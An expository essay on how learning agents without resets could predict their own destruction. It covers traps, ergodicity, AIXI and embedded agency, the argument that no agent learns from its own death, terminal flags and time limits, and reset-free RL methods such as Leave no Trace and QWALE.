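# Learning in a single lifetime and predicting one's own destruction

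## Background on learning agents, resets and traps

A program learning to play a video game improves over thousands of losses, because the game restarts after each one and the program can try something else. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that must fetch an object from a collapsed building in a single trial, without human help and past obstacles it has never encountered. If a falling ceiling destroys the robot, it cannot restart and learn from the failure.

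A single-lifetime learner is an agent that learns during one continuous run and is never reset to an earlier state. Some machine learning researchers study a version of this situation, called single-life reinforcement learning. How such an agent could form sound beliefs about its own destruction is partly a question about learning algorithms and partly one about ideal reasoners. Research on both describes agents in the same basic way.

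### Actions, percepts and value

Reinforcement learning is the study of algorithms that learn by trial and error to act in an unknown environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and whose observations are data from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

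The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. In this formalism, an environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action. The agent can learn only from its history, which gains no new information until a percept arrives.

The agent's aim is to collect reward. Over an endless run the total may be infinite, so theorists usually count later rewards for less. Under geometric discounting, the most common scheme, a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows the policy from now on:

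$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards 459 or more steps ahead together carry less than one per cent of the total weight, so such an agent in effect plans a few hundred steps ahead.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody will destroy the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. A single trip averages about 89 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one.

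If the robot keeps making trips for as long as it exists, the better route depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, applied here per trip instead of per time step to keep the sums simple. The robot survives each direct trip with probability 0.99, so the value of always going through the crowd satisfies $V = 89.1 + 0.99\gamma V$, which gives $V = 89.1/(1 - 0.99\gamma)$. Always taking the safe route is worth $80/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the crowd route is worth more, 817 points to 800, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth much less, 4,477 to 8,000. The two routes are worth the same when $\gamma$ is about 0.92.

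The calculation counts destruction only by ending the robot's earnings, so how much destruction matters depends on how much the robot values later trips. The calculation also takes the figure of 1% as given. Someone who knows the true probabilities faces a planning problem, which may be laborious but is well defined. A learning agent starts without the figure and has to obtain it.

### Episodes, resets and traps

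An episode is one bounded run of an agent in its environment, after which training usually starts again from an initial state. A reset is any outside intervention that returns the environment or the agent to a starting state. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a collection of Atari games for testing learning programs, in which an episode begins on the first frame after a reset command and ends when the game ends. The software can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto call tasks with no natural episodes "continuing tasks".

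A trap is a state, or a set of states, with low reward that no action leads out of. The definition in *TW-CRL* (2025) covers the second condition, that every action in a trap state leads to a trap state. Death is an extreme trap because a destroyed agent receives no more percepts, whereas a robot stuck at the bottom of a shaft with its cameras running can still learn about the shaft. Some irreversible changes are not traps, since a one-way door may lead to states with high reward.

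Small risks of irreversible failure add up. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, writes $\varepsilon_\tau$ for the probability that an agent passes from a recoverable state into an irreversible one at step $\tau$. The chance that it is still in a recoverable state after $t$ steps is then

$$\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}(1-\varepsilon_\tau)$$

The delivery robot in the crowd has a constant 1% risk per trip, so its chance of getting through ten trips is 90%, falling to 37% for a hundred and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. A reset every $T$ steps restarts the product, so it never covers more than $T$ steps.

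An agent without resets can avoid irreversible states forever even if it can never eliminate the risk of entering one, although *REVERSAL-BENCH* concludes otherwise. Its chance of never being trapped shrinks to zero if the risks at each step add up to infinity, as a constant 1% does, but not if the risk falls fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of never being trapped. A single-lifetime learner therefore has some chance of avoiding traps if it lowers its risk quickly, but to do that it would presumably need some idea of where the risk lies.

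Much of reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by assuming that the environment is ergodic. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an ergodic environment as one where an agent can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. No mistake in such an environment is permanent, because some policy always leads back to the state the agent left, and the agent loses only the reward it forgoes on the way. If the way back is long, an agent that discounts steeply may still lose most of what it cares about. But an agent that runs for long enough can try everything, recover from its mistakes and learn from the results.

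A reset also lets an agent recover from any mistake, because it adds a path from every state back to the start. Leike makes this point about Atari games, where an agent that loses has not really failed from its own perspective and is just back at the beginning. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), every earlier proof that a learner's losses relative to the best policy stay small in the long run needed some restrictive assumption, such as periodic resets or ergodicity, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel consider ergodicity unrealistic for most physical systems, because they would break before anyone had explored them properly.

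"Ergodic" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. Leike calls an environment ergodic only if the agent gets from any state to any other under *every* policy, and "weakly communicating" if some policy suffices. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's endless run. The delivery robot in the crowd fails this test because many robots average 89 points on their first trip, while each robot's long-run average is zero. It passes their looser, asymptotic version because every robot is eventually destroyed, so both averages are zero in the long run. Equal averages therefore don't rule out a fatal trap, and judging whether a mistake is permanent requires knowing which states the agent can still reach.

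### Priors and the ideal agent AIXI

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete model of a possible environment, and a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. After each percept, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the percept under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the delivery robot has two hypotheses about a side corridor. The first, with a prior of 0.2, is that the corridor is blocked on half of all trips. The second, with a prior of 0.8, is that it is blocked on one trip in ten. The robot then finds the corridor blocked. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a blockage gives 0.10 and 0.08, which normalize to about 0.56 and 0.44, so the first hypothesis is now more likely than the second.

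Because the rule updates weights by multiplication, it cannot raise the weight of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. It also cannot change the ratio between the weights of two hypotheses that gave the same probability to every percept the agent has actually received, however long the history.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the standard result for Bayesian prediction. If an agent considers countably many hypotheses and gives the true one positive weight, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The guarantee is narrower for an agent that acts. Leike shows that a Bayesian agent learns to correctly estimate the value of the policy it follows, but it may not learn the value of actions it never takes.

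This leaves the choice of prior. On what Sterkenburg describes as the established view among Bayesians, rationality does not dictate one, and any prior rests on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. The best-known attempt to do better is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It covers all computable hypotheses (strictly, a somewhat larger class) and weights each one by the length of its shortest program. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the compact formula:

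$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)} \cdot \nu$$

Here $\nu$ runs over the hypotheses, $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, and the agent predicts with the weighted mixture $\xi$. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) connects the preference for short programs with Occam's razor, and the use of nonzero weights for all hypotheses with Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations.

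The prior is not fully neutral, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike proves that some choices make an agent with this prior behave very badly.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines Solomonoff's prior with sequential decision theory to define AIXI, an agent that at each step takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture $\xi$. To find that action, AIXI considers every sequence of actions and percepts that might follow. In the simplest version, given in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the search runs to the end of a lifetime whose length is a parameter of the formula. The time of death is therefore fixed in advance in this version, and AIXI's actions cannot bring it forward.

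Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. The obstacle already arises for prediction, since no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and, at each step, output a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Leike shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no algorithm can settle on AIXI's choices by repeatedly revising its answer. Algorithms of that kind can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI in value.

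Theorists use AIXI for proofs. It has unlimited computation and a very broad prior, so if it cannot do something, a shortage of computing power is not the reason. Conclusions drawn from AIXI about practical systems are less reliable. Leike treats AIXI as an abstract description of intelligence rather than a design to follow, and remarks that neural network methods easily outperform the existing approximations to it.

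### Cartesian and embedded agents

In the loop of action and percept, the agent and the environment are separate and exchange only signals. An agent modelled this way is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, though Leike and others call it "dualistic". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. This model is accurate for programs that play chess or Go, as Leike points out, because no move on the board can damage the computer that chose it.

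AIXI is Cartesian by construction. Its hypotheses are programs that produce percepts in response to actions. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the computable worlds in its hypotheses can contain it.

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei with Emmy, who acts in the real world. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and other things in the world can break those parts.

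Any physical robot is in Emmy's position, whatever formalism its designers had in mind. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a reward that depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body. He expects it to need a teacher at first, since it would start with essentially no knowledge of our world and would otherwise run out of battery. AIXI treats the battery level as one more thing that affects rewards, but the battery also powers the computation that selects the next action, and the Cartesian loop does not represent that dependence. The worry that such an agent would therefore wreck its own hardware is called the anvil problem.

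In 2016, Leike considered decision theory for embedded agents underdeveloped. Work on it continues. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends Hutter's framework to define a universally intelligent agent that is part of its own environment.

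## The argument that no agent can learn from its own death

An agent learns from an event when the event changes what it perceives afterwards and the agent revises its beliefs in response. A dead agent can do neither. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent learns from an event only if it receives a percept after the event and updates on that percept.
2. Death permanently ends an agent's percepts and its updates.
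3. Nobody resets the agent after its death.
4. The agent's choices depend on how likely it takes death to be.
5. Therefore the agent's estimate of that likelihood comes from something other than its own deaths.

An agent that cannot learn from its own death can still learn about death in other ways. A robot can watch a hydraulic press crush another robot of the same model, or read a warning in the manual. People avoid falling anvils even though they have never died. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI is badly equipped to foresee its own destruction. In the comments on the essay, a statistician called Cyan reported being unable to grasp what it is like not to exist, but knowing that death would end learning and acting. Cyan thought an AI needed to know only that much.

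### What the premises require

An agent can learn a lot just before it dies, but to learn from the death itself it would still need a later percept. A robot falling down a shaft may see the floor approaching and correctly conclude that the impact will destroy it, but it draws this conclusion from the fall and from what it already knew about impacts. If a net outside the camera's view had caught it at the last moment, its percepts until then would have been the same. An agent can also reach new conclusions by thinking, without any new percept, but it does that thinking before it dies and so cannot use the outcome.

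The premise that death ends percepts and updates is close to a definition. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as seeing no more percepts and taking no more actions. In this formalism, an agent that receives no more percepts also takes no more actions, because its policy cannot choose the next action until the next percept arrives.

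Bensinger published anonymous comments from three AIXI researchers, one of whom saw no real difference between an end to observations and an unchanging observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises value makes the same choices whether its percepts stop or it enters a state that returns one special percept and zero reward forever. On the second description, the agent formally receives a percept after its death and could update on it, but the update would be useless because no action gets the agent out of that state. Anyone who prefers this description can weaken the premise to say that death ends all learning the agent could act on, and the argument still holds.

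The premise about choices is true in most cases but not all. The delivery robot from the background section is an example where it holds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, the safe route is worth 8,000 points. If the crowd destroys the robot with probability $p$ on each trip, the direct route is worth more only when

$$\frac{90(1-p)}{1-0.99(1-p)} > 8000,$$

which means a risk below about one in 800. A robot that believes the risk is one in 1,000 and a robot that believes it is one in 500 should therefore take different routes. If the safest route also paid the most, the estimate would make no difference.

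An agent may also have no explicit estimate of its risk of destruction. A robot with a fixed rule to avoid crowds has none, but its rule is right only if the risk exceeds one in 800. The rule had to be set correctly, whether by a person or some other process, without evidence from this robot's death.

### Damage, pauses and shutdowns

Many misfortunes resemble death but do not permanently end an agent's percepts. The argument applies only to events the agent cannot learn from.

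| Event | Percepts afterwards | Can the agent learn from it? | Can the agent act on the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | None | No | No |
| Damage, such as a lost arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fewer means |
| Pause with memory intact | Yes, once it resumes | Yes | Yes |
| Incapacity: sensors work, motors do not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erasure of the agent's memory of the event | Yes | Only from records elsewhere | Only after finding such records |

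Shutdown has no row of its own because it can be either a pause or death. It is a pause if somebody later restarts the agent with its memory intact, and death if nobody ever does. Nothing at the moment of switching off determines which it is. An agent that has come back from a hundred shutdowns has learned about pauses, but it has no direct experience of a shutdown that would end its learning.

An AI that loses its robot body may be damaged but not destroyed. In a reply to a commenter, Bensinger compares a robot body to a robot arm, assuming that the software runs somewhere else. Destroying the body then limits what the AI can do without directly harming the software. The same accident is fatal to a robot that carries its only computer in its chest.

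An agent can also fail to learn from an event it survives, if the event erases its memory of what happened. Bensinger considers teaching AIXI not to tamper with its own recent memories by letting it do so and then punishing it. This fails if the tampering makes AIXI forget that it tampered. AIXI would go on receiving percepts and could make the same mistake every day. Unlike a dead agent, though, it may still come across a log file or a witness that reveals the tampering.

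### Who the learner is

The argument does not apply to learning algorithms whose guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that such algorithms essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. A program that plays Atari games can do this safely because only the character on the screen dies.

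The learner here is the training program, not the character that dies in the game, because the program carries the updates forward. For the program, the end of a lost game is an ordinary percept with a low reward. The program can also be destroyed, for instance if a fire burns the only copy, but lost games contain no examples of that.

Restarting a destroyed agent helps it avoid the same death only if some information about that death survives. Suppose a robot is destroyed by falling down a shaft, and an operator restores its memory from a backup made that morning. The restored robot knows only what it knew when the backup was made, and it will walk towards the same shaft unless someone tells it what happened. Animal populations adapt through the deaths of their members, although the dead animals learn nothing.

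A commenter on Bensinger's essay, itaibn0, proposed a harder case, in which a single AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places that share all their data. Destroying one machine stops the agent from observing or acting in that place, and the agent can learn this pattern. itaibn0 asked whether such an agent would still be irrational about the destruction of all its machines.

An agent spread over ten machines can learn from losing the first nine, because each loss only damages it, but it cannot learn from losing the tenth. It has to predict the effect of the last loss by generalising from the earlier damage, as the argument's conclusion requires. This seems easy, since each earlier loss removed some of the agent's influence and the last would remove the rest. The commenter also saw a limit to the example. If somebody cuts the connections between the machines, the agent splits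 into several agents, and it becomes unclear whether they can learn sensible behaviour.

### The two levers

A small example shows how much an agent's choice can depend on an estimate that it cannot get from experience. An agent has two levers and a run of 1,000 steps. The first lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The agent has never tried the second, but it knows that the lever either kills it, leaving a reward of 0 from then on, or gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the lever being fatal.

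Pulling the untried lever at once is worth $1000(1-p)$ on average, and staying with the known lever is worth 500. The agent should therefore pull only if $p$ is below one half. Waiting does not help. If the agent waits $t$ steps and then pulls, it can expect

$$0.5t + (1-p)(1000-t),$$

which rises or falls steadily with $t$, so the best plan is to pull at once or never. Discounting later rewards shrinks both options by the same factor and leaves the threshold at one half.

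Nothing the agent experienced could have set $p$. As long as it uses the known lever, it receives 0.5 at each step, as both hypotheses predict, so Bayes' rule leaves $p$ unchanged. An agent that starts with $p = 0.6$ still has $p = 0.6$ after 999 steps. If it pulls the untried lever and lives, $p$ falls to 0. If the lever kills it, the evidence would justify raising $p$ to 1, but the agent no longer exists to make that update.

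Compare an agent that starts at 0.4 with one that starts at 0.6. The first pulls the lever immediately, and collects 1,000 if it is good or dies if it is fatal. The second never pulls it, so it collects 500 either way and never learns which kind of lever it was. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) argues more generally that AIXI does not explore enough to correct its prior, so it keeps the prior's bias indefinitely. Martin and colleagues describe the same effect with a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about whether jumping kills, so its belief about jumping does not change.

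The example is deliberately simple, and in a richer world ordinary experience could change $p$. Suppose that 90% of fatal levers carry a red mark and only 10% of good ones do. An agent that starts at $p = 0.4$ should move to about 0.86 if it sees a red mark and to about 0.07 if it doesn't. Either way, it now has good reason for its choice, but it needs both percentages to make the update. It could learn how often good levers carry the mark by pulling many levers and surviving, but the figure for fatal levers has to come from its prior or from watching what happens to others.

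One might hope to do without $p$ by choosing a plan that is tolerable whichever hypothesis is true. The usual measure is regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward of the best policy for the world it is in. If the agent pulls the untried lever after $t$ steps, its regret is

$$500 - 0.5t = 0.5(1000-t)$$

in the fatal world, where the best policy never pulls, and

$$1000 - \left(0.5t + (1000-t)\right) = 0.5t$$

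in the good world, where the best policy pulls at once. The two always add up to 500, so one of them is at least 250. Pulling at the halfway point achieves exactly 250 in both worlds. Tossing a coin at the start to decide between pulling at once and never pulling achieves the same on average, and no other way of randomising improves the worst case, because the two average regrets still add up to 500.

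Irreversibility accounts for nearly all of this loss. If the bad lever paid 0 only while the agent was pulling it, the agent could try it once, lose 0.5 and go back to the known lever. Its worst-case loss over 1,000 steps would be 0.5 instead of 250. When the bad lever is fatal, the lowest worst-case loss the agent can achieve is always a quarter of the number of steps, so it grows with the length of the run.

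Riou and Honda (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, prove a similar result for bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. They show that if the process stops when the player is ruined, no policy can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, as good policies can when ruin is impossible. They instead seek policies that can't be improved in one problem without doing worse in another. In the two-lever example, every pulling time meets this standard, because pulling one step earlier gains 0.5 in the good world and loses 0.5 in the fatal one.

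An older and starker example is Hutter's "HeavenHell" problem, which appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The first action fixes all later rewards at either 1 or 0, and the two possible worlds differ only in which action leads to which reward. Hutter concludes that no single agent can do well in both. He suggests that it would be fairer to count the bad choice as one mistake than as the loss of every later reward, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. That is a sensible way to judge the agent's reasoning, but the agent still loses the rewards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* groups the assumptions that let a learner avoid this problem into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help.

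Hutter's hell is a trap rather than death, because the agent in it still receives percepts. The calculations are the same for both, since each yields zero reward forever, so the difficulty of choosing between the levers comes from irreversibility in general. If the agent dies, it also never finds out which world it was in, whereas an agent stuck in hell could warn another agent if it had a way to send a message.

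### Ignorance and bias

The anonymous specialist who saw no difference between death and permanent blackness objected more broadly that AIXI may well drop an anvil on itself before it learns that this is a bad idea, but so might any learner, including a person, whether or not it understands its own algorithm. Cyan made a similar point from experience, saying that without precautions and constant supervision by their parents, Cyan's children would long ago have been maimed or killed by that sort of mistake. Bensinger agreed, and added that an agent needs large and representative data as well as the right design.

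The premises apply to every agent. The objection does not refute them, but it shows that they give no reason to prefer one design to another. If no possible learner can solve the two-lever problem, AIXI's failure to solve it is not evidence of a defect in AIXI.

Bensinger's reply to another commenter contains an answer. He distinguishes mistakes that come from small or unrepresentative data from mistakes that come from a biased prior. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone. A Cartesian agent might do the same because its prior assumes an anvil cannot affect its thinking. More experience of the right kind would have saved the newborn, but not the Cartesian agent.

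Bensinger considers it trivial to complain that AIXI lacks data, because nobody could build an agent that has all of it. Theorists call an idealised agent that knows its true environment from the start, and so makes no mistakes from ignorance, AIμ. AIXI is meant to be a more limited standard for reasoning, one that is supposed to go wrong only when its data are inadequate. Bensinger argues that a physical AIXI would also go wrong because of its prior.

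The distinction is harder to apply to death than to other subjects, because an agent can never observe some of the relevant data. Suppose a robot has watched a press crush a thousand other robots. One hypothesis is that the press destroys any robot put into it, and another is that it destroys every robot except this one, whose percepts would continue. Everything the robot has seen is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the thousand crushed robots have not changed the ratio between their probabilities. If the robot's prior favoured the first hypothesis by a hundred to one, it still favours it by a hundred to one. If the prior favoured the second, watching another thousand robots be crushed would not change that either.

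Most people would rightly call the second hypothesis absurd, since it exempts one robot for no reason, but their judgement relies on a prior that penalises unexplained exceptions. Even an agent with excellent evidence about the deaths of others needs such a prior to apply that evidence to itself. A badly informed robot with a sound prior would learn to fear the press after seeing a few accidents, while a robot whose prior gives the first hypothesis no weight, or far too little, would never learn to fear it by watching.

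No agent can learn from its own death, so every agent must rely on its prior, its model of the world or the experience of others to predict it. This modest claim follows from the premises and is not an objection to any design, since an adult who has never died can be very good at predicting what would be fatal. A stronger claim is that some designs are also biased, so that they cannot properly predict their own death however much indirect evidence they receive. The bias would come from the hypotheses they can entertain or the weights they give those hypotheses.

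The strong claim depends on the modest one. If an agent could die and then update, a bad prior about death would usually do limited harm, since one death would provide strong evidence against it. But the modest claim alone does not support the strong one, because an agent that cannot learn from its death can still have a sound prior about it. Ignorance and bias also have different remedies. Warnings, examples and supervision can reduce ignorance but never eliminate it. Bensinger hopes that designers might remove bias completely, but they would have to change how the agent forms or weighs its hypotheses.

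It is still disputed whether the strong claim is true of AIXI. The specialist thought that AIXI could learn how its observations and rewards depend on its actions, and that this was all it needed to treat destruction sensibly. Bensinger doubted that AIXI's prior would let it learn this, but he accepted in his exchange with Cyan that the question could be answered clearly. He wrote that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually develops one.

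## What episode resets hide and what reset-free research assumes

A simulated walking robot may fall thousands of times during training and rarely fall by the end. It seems to learn about fatal mistakes by making them. This works because the training program keeps running after each fall, and because a programmer has specified in advance what value to assign to a fall.

### The terminal flag

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software interface between learning programs and simulated environments. The designer of each environment decides which states are terminal, meaning they end the episode. After a terminal state, the program must reset the environment before taking another step.

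Many learning algorithms estimate $V(s)$, the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, they move the estimate for $s$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)V(s'),$$

where the terminal flag $d$ is 1 if $s'$ is terminal and 0 otherwise. Using one estimate to correct another like this is known as bootstrapping.

Suppose the walking robot earns 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so walking forever is worth 100. On an ordinary step, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. On a step that ends in a fall, the flag removes the second term and the target is 1. If the fall was already unavoidable one step earlier, the target for that state drops to 1.99, and the target for the state before it drops to 2.97. Over many falls, the low values spread back to states where the robot could still have acted differently.

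The learner discovers by experience where falls happen, but not what follows them, because the flag fixes the value of everything after a fall at zero. Theorists often represent this as a state with zero reward that the agent never leaves. The choice of zero affects which behavior the learner prefers. If the robot received a reward of −1 per step instead of +1, walking forever would be worth −100, and the learner would come to prefer falling over.

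### Time limits and real endings

An episode can also end because the researchers chose to stop it. By default, an episode with the simulated runner HalfCheetah ends after 1,000 steps, whatever the runner is doing. Towers and colleagues call this truncation, as opposed to termination. The runner could have kept earning reward, so $d$ should stay at 0 if the aim is a policy that keeps running.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes setting the flag to 1 anyway as a common mistake. The program then records deaths that never happened. The walking robot's target at step 1,000 becomes 1, although the same posture at step 500 had a target of 100. A learner whose input doesn't include the elapsed time gets contradictory targets for the same state and learns a value between them.

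The remedy is to keep bootstrapping at time limits. Pardo and colleagues did this when training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, especially for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which reach the time limit more readily.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, and then the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem called Last Moment. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump, which gives a reward of 1 but lands it in a trap where every later step gives $-1$. The best plan is to jump on the last step, because the episode ends before the trap gives any negative reward. Without a reset, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, the same jump has a discounted return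 of $1 - 99 = -98$. An agent trained with resets can therefore correctly learn to enter a trap that would ruin it if the episode continued. Similarly, when the simulated robot Hopper could see the time remaining in a 300-step episode, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Treating a death as a time limit is the opposite mistake, and it bears more directly on the argument about learning from death. The target for a fatal step is then $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the state that step leads to. No recorded step starts from $s'$, so no target directly corrects the estimate $V(s')$, which depends instead on the learner's initial settings and on how it generalises from other states. If the learner represents a fallen robot much like a walking one, it may value falling almost as highly as taking another step.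 Ten thousand recorded falls need not help, because each target contains the same uncorrected estimate. Someone must therefore specify that death ends the rewards, even if the training program keeps running after every death, unless the program also records the zero rewards that follow.

### Learning to undo mistakes

Resets take almost no effort in a simulator, but with a physical robot somebody usually has to put everything back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce this work by training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state.

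The reset policy also acts as a safety check. Before the forward policy takes an action, the program checks the reset policy's value estimate for that action. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this value estimates the probability of getting back. When the value is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, the program requests a "hard" reset, which on a real robot means human help.

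Some of the simulated tasks allow irreversible mistakes, such as a robot arm knocking a puck out of its workspace or a running robot going over a cliff. In the puck task, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many hard resets. In one of the cliff tasks, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward.

The episode continues after the agent goes over the cliff. The agent stays at the bottom, fails to get back and learns from the failure until the hard reset arrives. Without that reset, it would be trapped there but not dead. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Robotics engineers thus encountered much the same limit that the argument describes.

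The words "or a similar one" allow for generalisation, since a robot that has been stuck in a ditch may also keep away from a ravine. The program trains several value estimates, usually 20, from different random starting points so that such judgements depend less on one unreliable estimate. It can then abort when all of the estimates, their average, or any one of them is below the threshold. In a small grid world, the program explored efficiently only under the most permissive rule, and under the two stricter rules it failed to solve the task at high thresholds. In the more realistic simulations, the choice of rule made little difference.

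*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) later gave the problem a general definition, in which the environment draws a starting state only once and the agent then acts without end. The paper proposes scoring the agent either by how well its learned policy performs from a normal starting state or by its average reward over its whole lifetime.

Their benchmark, EARL, is less strict than the definition because it still resets the environment, though only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Ordinary training typically resets every 100 to 1,000. In the framework, an environment is reversible only if it is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. In other environments the agent can make irreversible mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues let it request outside help.

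Even with rare resets, existing algorithms struggled. On a task where a robot arm had to insert a peg, an algorithm with frequent resets scored 1.00 out of 1, and the best method without frequent resets scored 0.02. Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets keep an agent near the starting and goal states, whereas an agent left to itself drifts away. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a similar pattern in a salad-making task. Agents trained with resets solved 12% of the test tasks, and agents trained without them solved none, often because they got stuck in corners or in areas with no resources.

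A better policy could get an agent out of a corner, but not out of a trap. These results show that learning without resets is hard even when mistakes can be undone, so a poor score on such a benchmark is little evidence of permanent loss. Some of the difficulty may even be useful. When Sharma and colleagues tested final policies for moving a mug around a table from unfamiliar starting positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two policies trained with few resets lost 2% and 14.3%.

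### One life that the agent cannot lose

Reset-free training usually aims to produce a policy that can do a task repeatedly. In the single-life setting of Chen and colleagues, the agent has to do a new task once, as quickly as possible. The trial ends when the agent succeeds or, in the experiments, after 200,000 steps. The agent starts with experience from a related environment, gathered over many episodes of ordinary training with resets.

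The method, QWALE (Q-weighted adversarial learning), trains a separate network, called a discriminator, while the agent acts. The discriminator learns to distinguish states in the earlier data from states the agent is visiting now. The agent receives extra reward for states that the discriminator classifies as earlier, which draws it back to familiar states after something unexpected has pushed it away. GAIL, an existing imitation method, does this too, but it weights all the earlier data equally. QWALE weights each earlier state by $\exp(Q - b)$, where $Q$ is the value the agent learned for that state beforehand and $b$ is the value of its present state, so the agent is drawn most strongly towards states with a higher estimated value than its present one.

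The table gives the number of successes in ten runs. "Fine-tuning" means that the agent simply continued ordinary reinforcement learning from its pretrained policy.

| Task | What is new in the single life | Fine-tuning | Better of two GAIL versions | QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug on a table | The mug starts in a new place | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Move a point to a target | A strong wind | 1 | 5 | 8 |
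| Run as HalfCheetah | Hurdles | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both are open at once | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Chen and colleagues report that QWALE achieves 20 to 60% more success than existing methods. Its relative gain over the better GAIL version in each row ranges from about 13% to 60%. QWALE did best on every task, but with ten runs per cell, some of the differences amount to one or two runs.

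The windy task also shows that training in a related environment can be worse than no training. An agent that learned from scratch succeeded in eight of ten runs, as often as QWALE, although it took about twice as many steps on average. The fine-tuned agent, which started with a trained policy, succeeded once. Learning from scratch could work in this task because no mistake was permanent.

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the environment has "no sink states beyond a terminal success state". A sink state is one that the agent cannot leave, so an agent in this setting can always recover. They modified HalfCheetah so that the runner could get up again, with difficulty, after flipping over. A run fails when the agent runs out of steps. The agent has a single life but, unlike the rescue robot that motivates the work, it cannot be destroyed.

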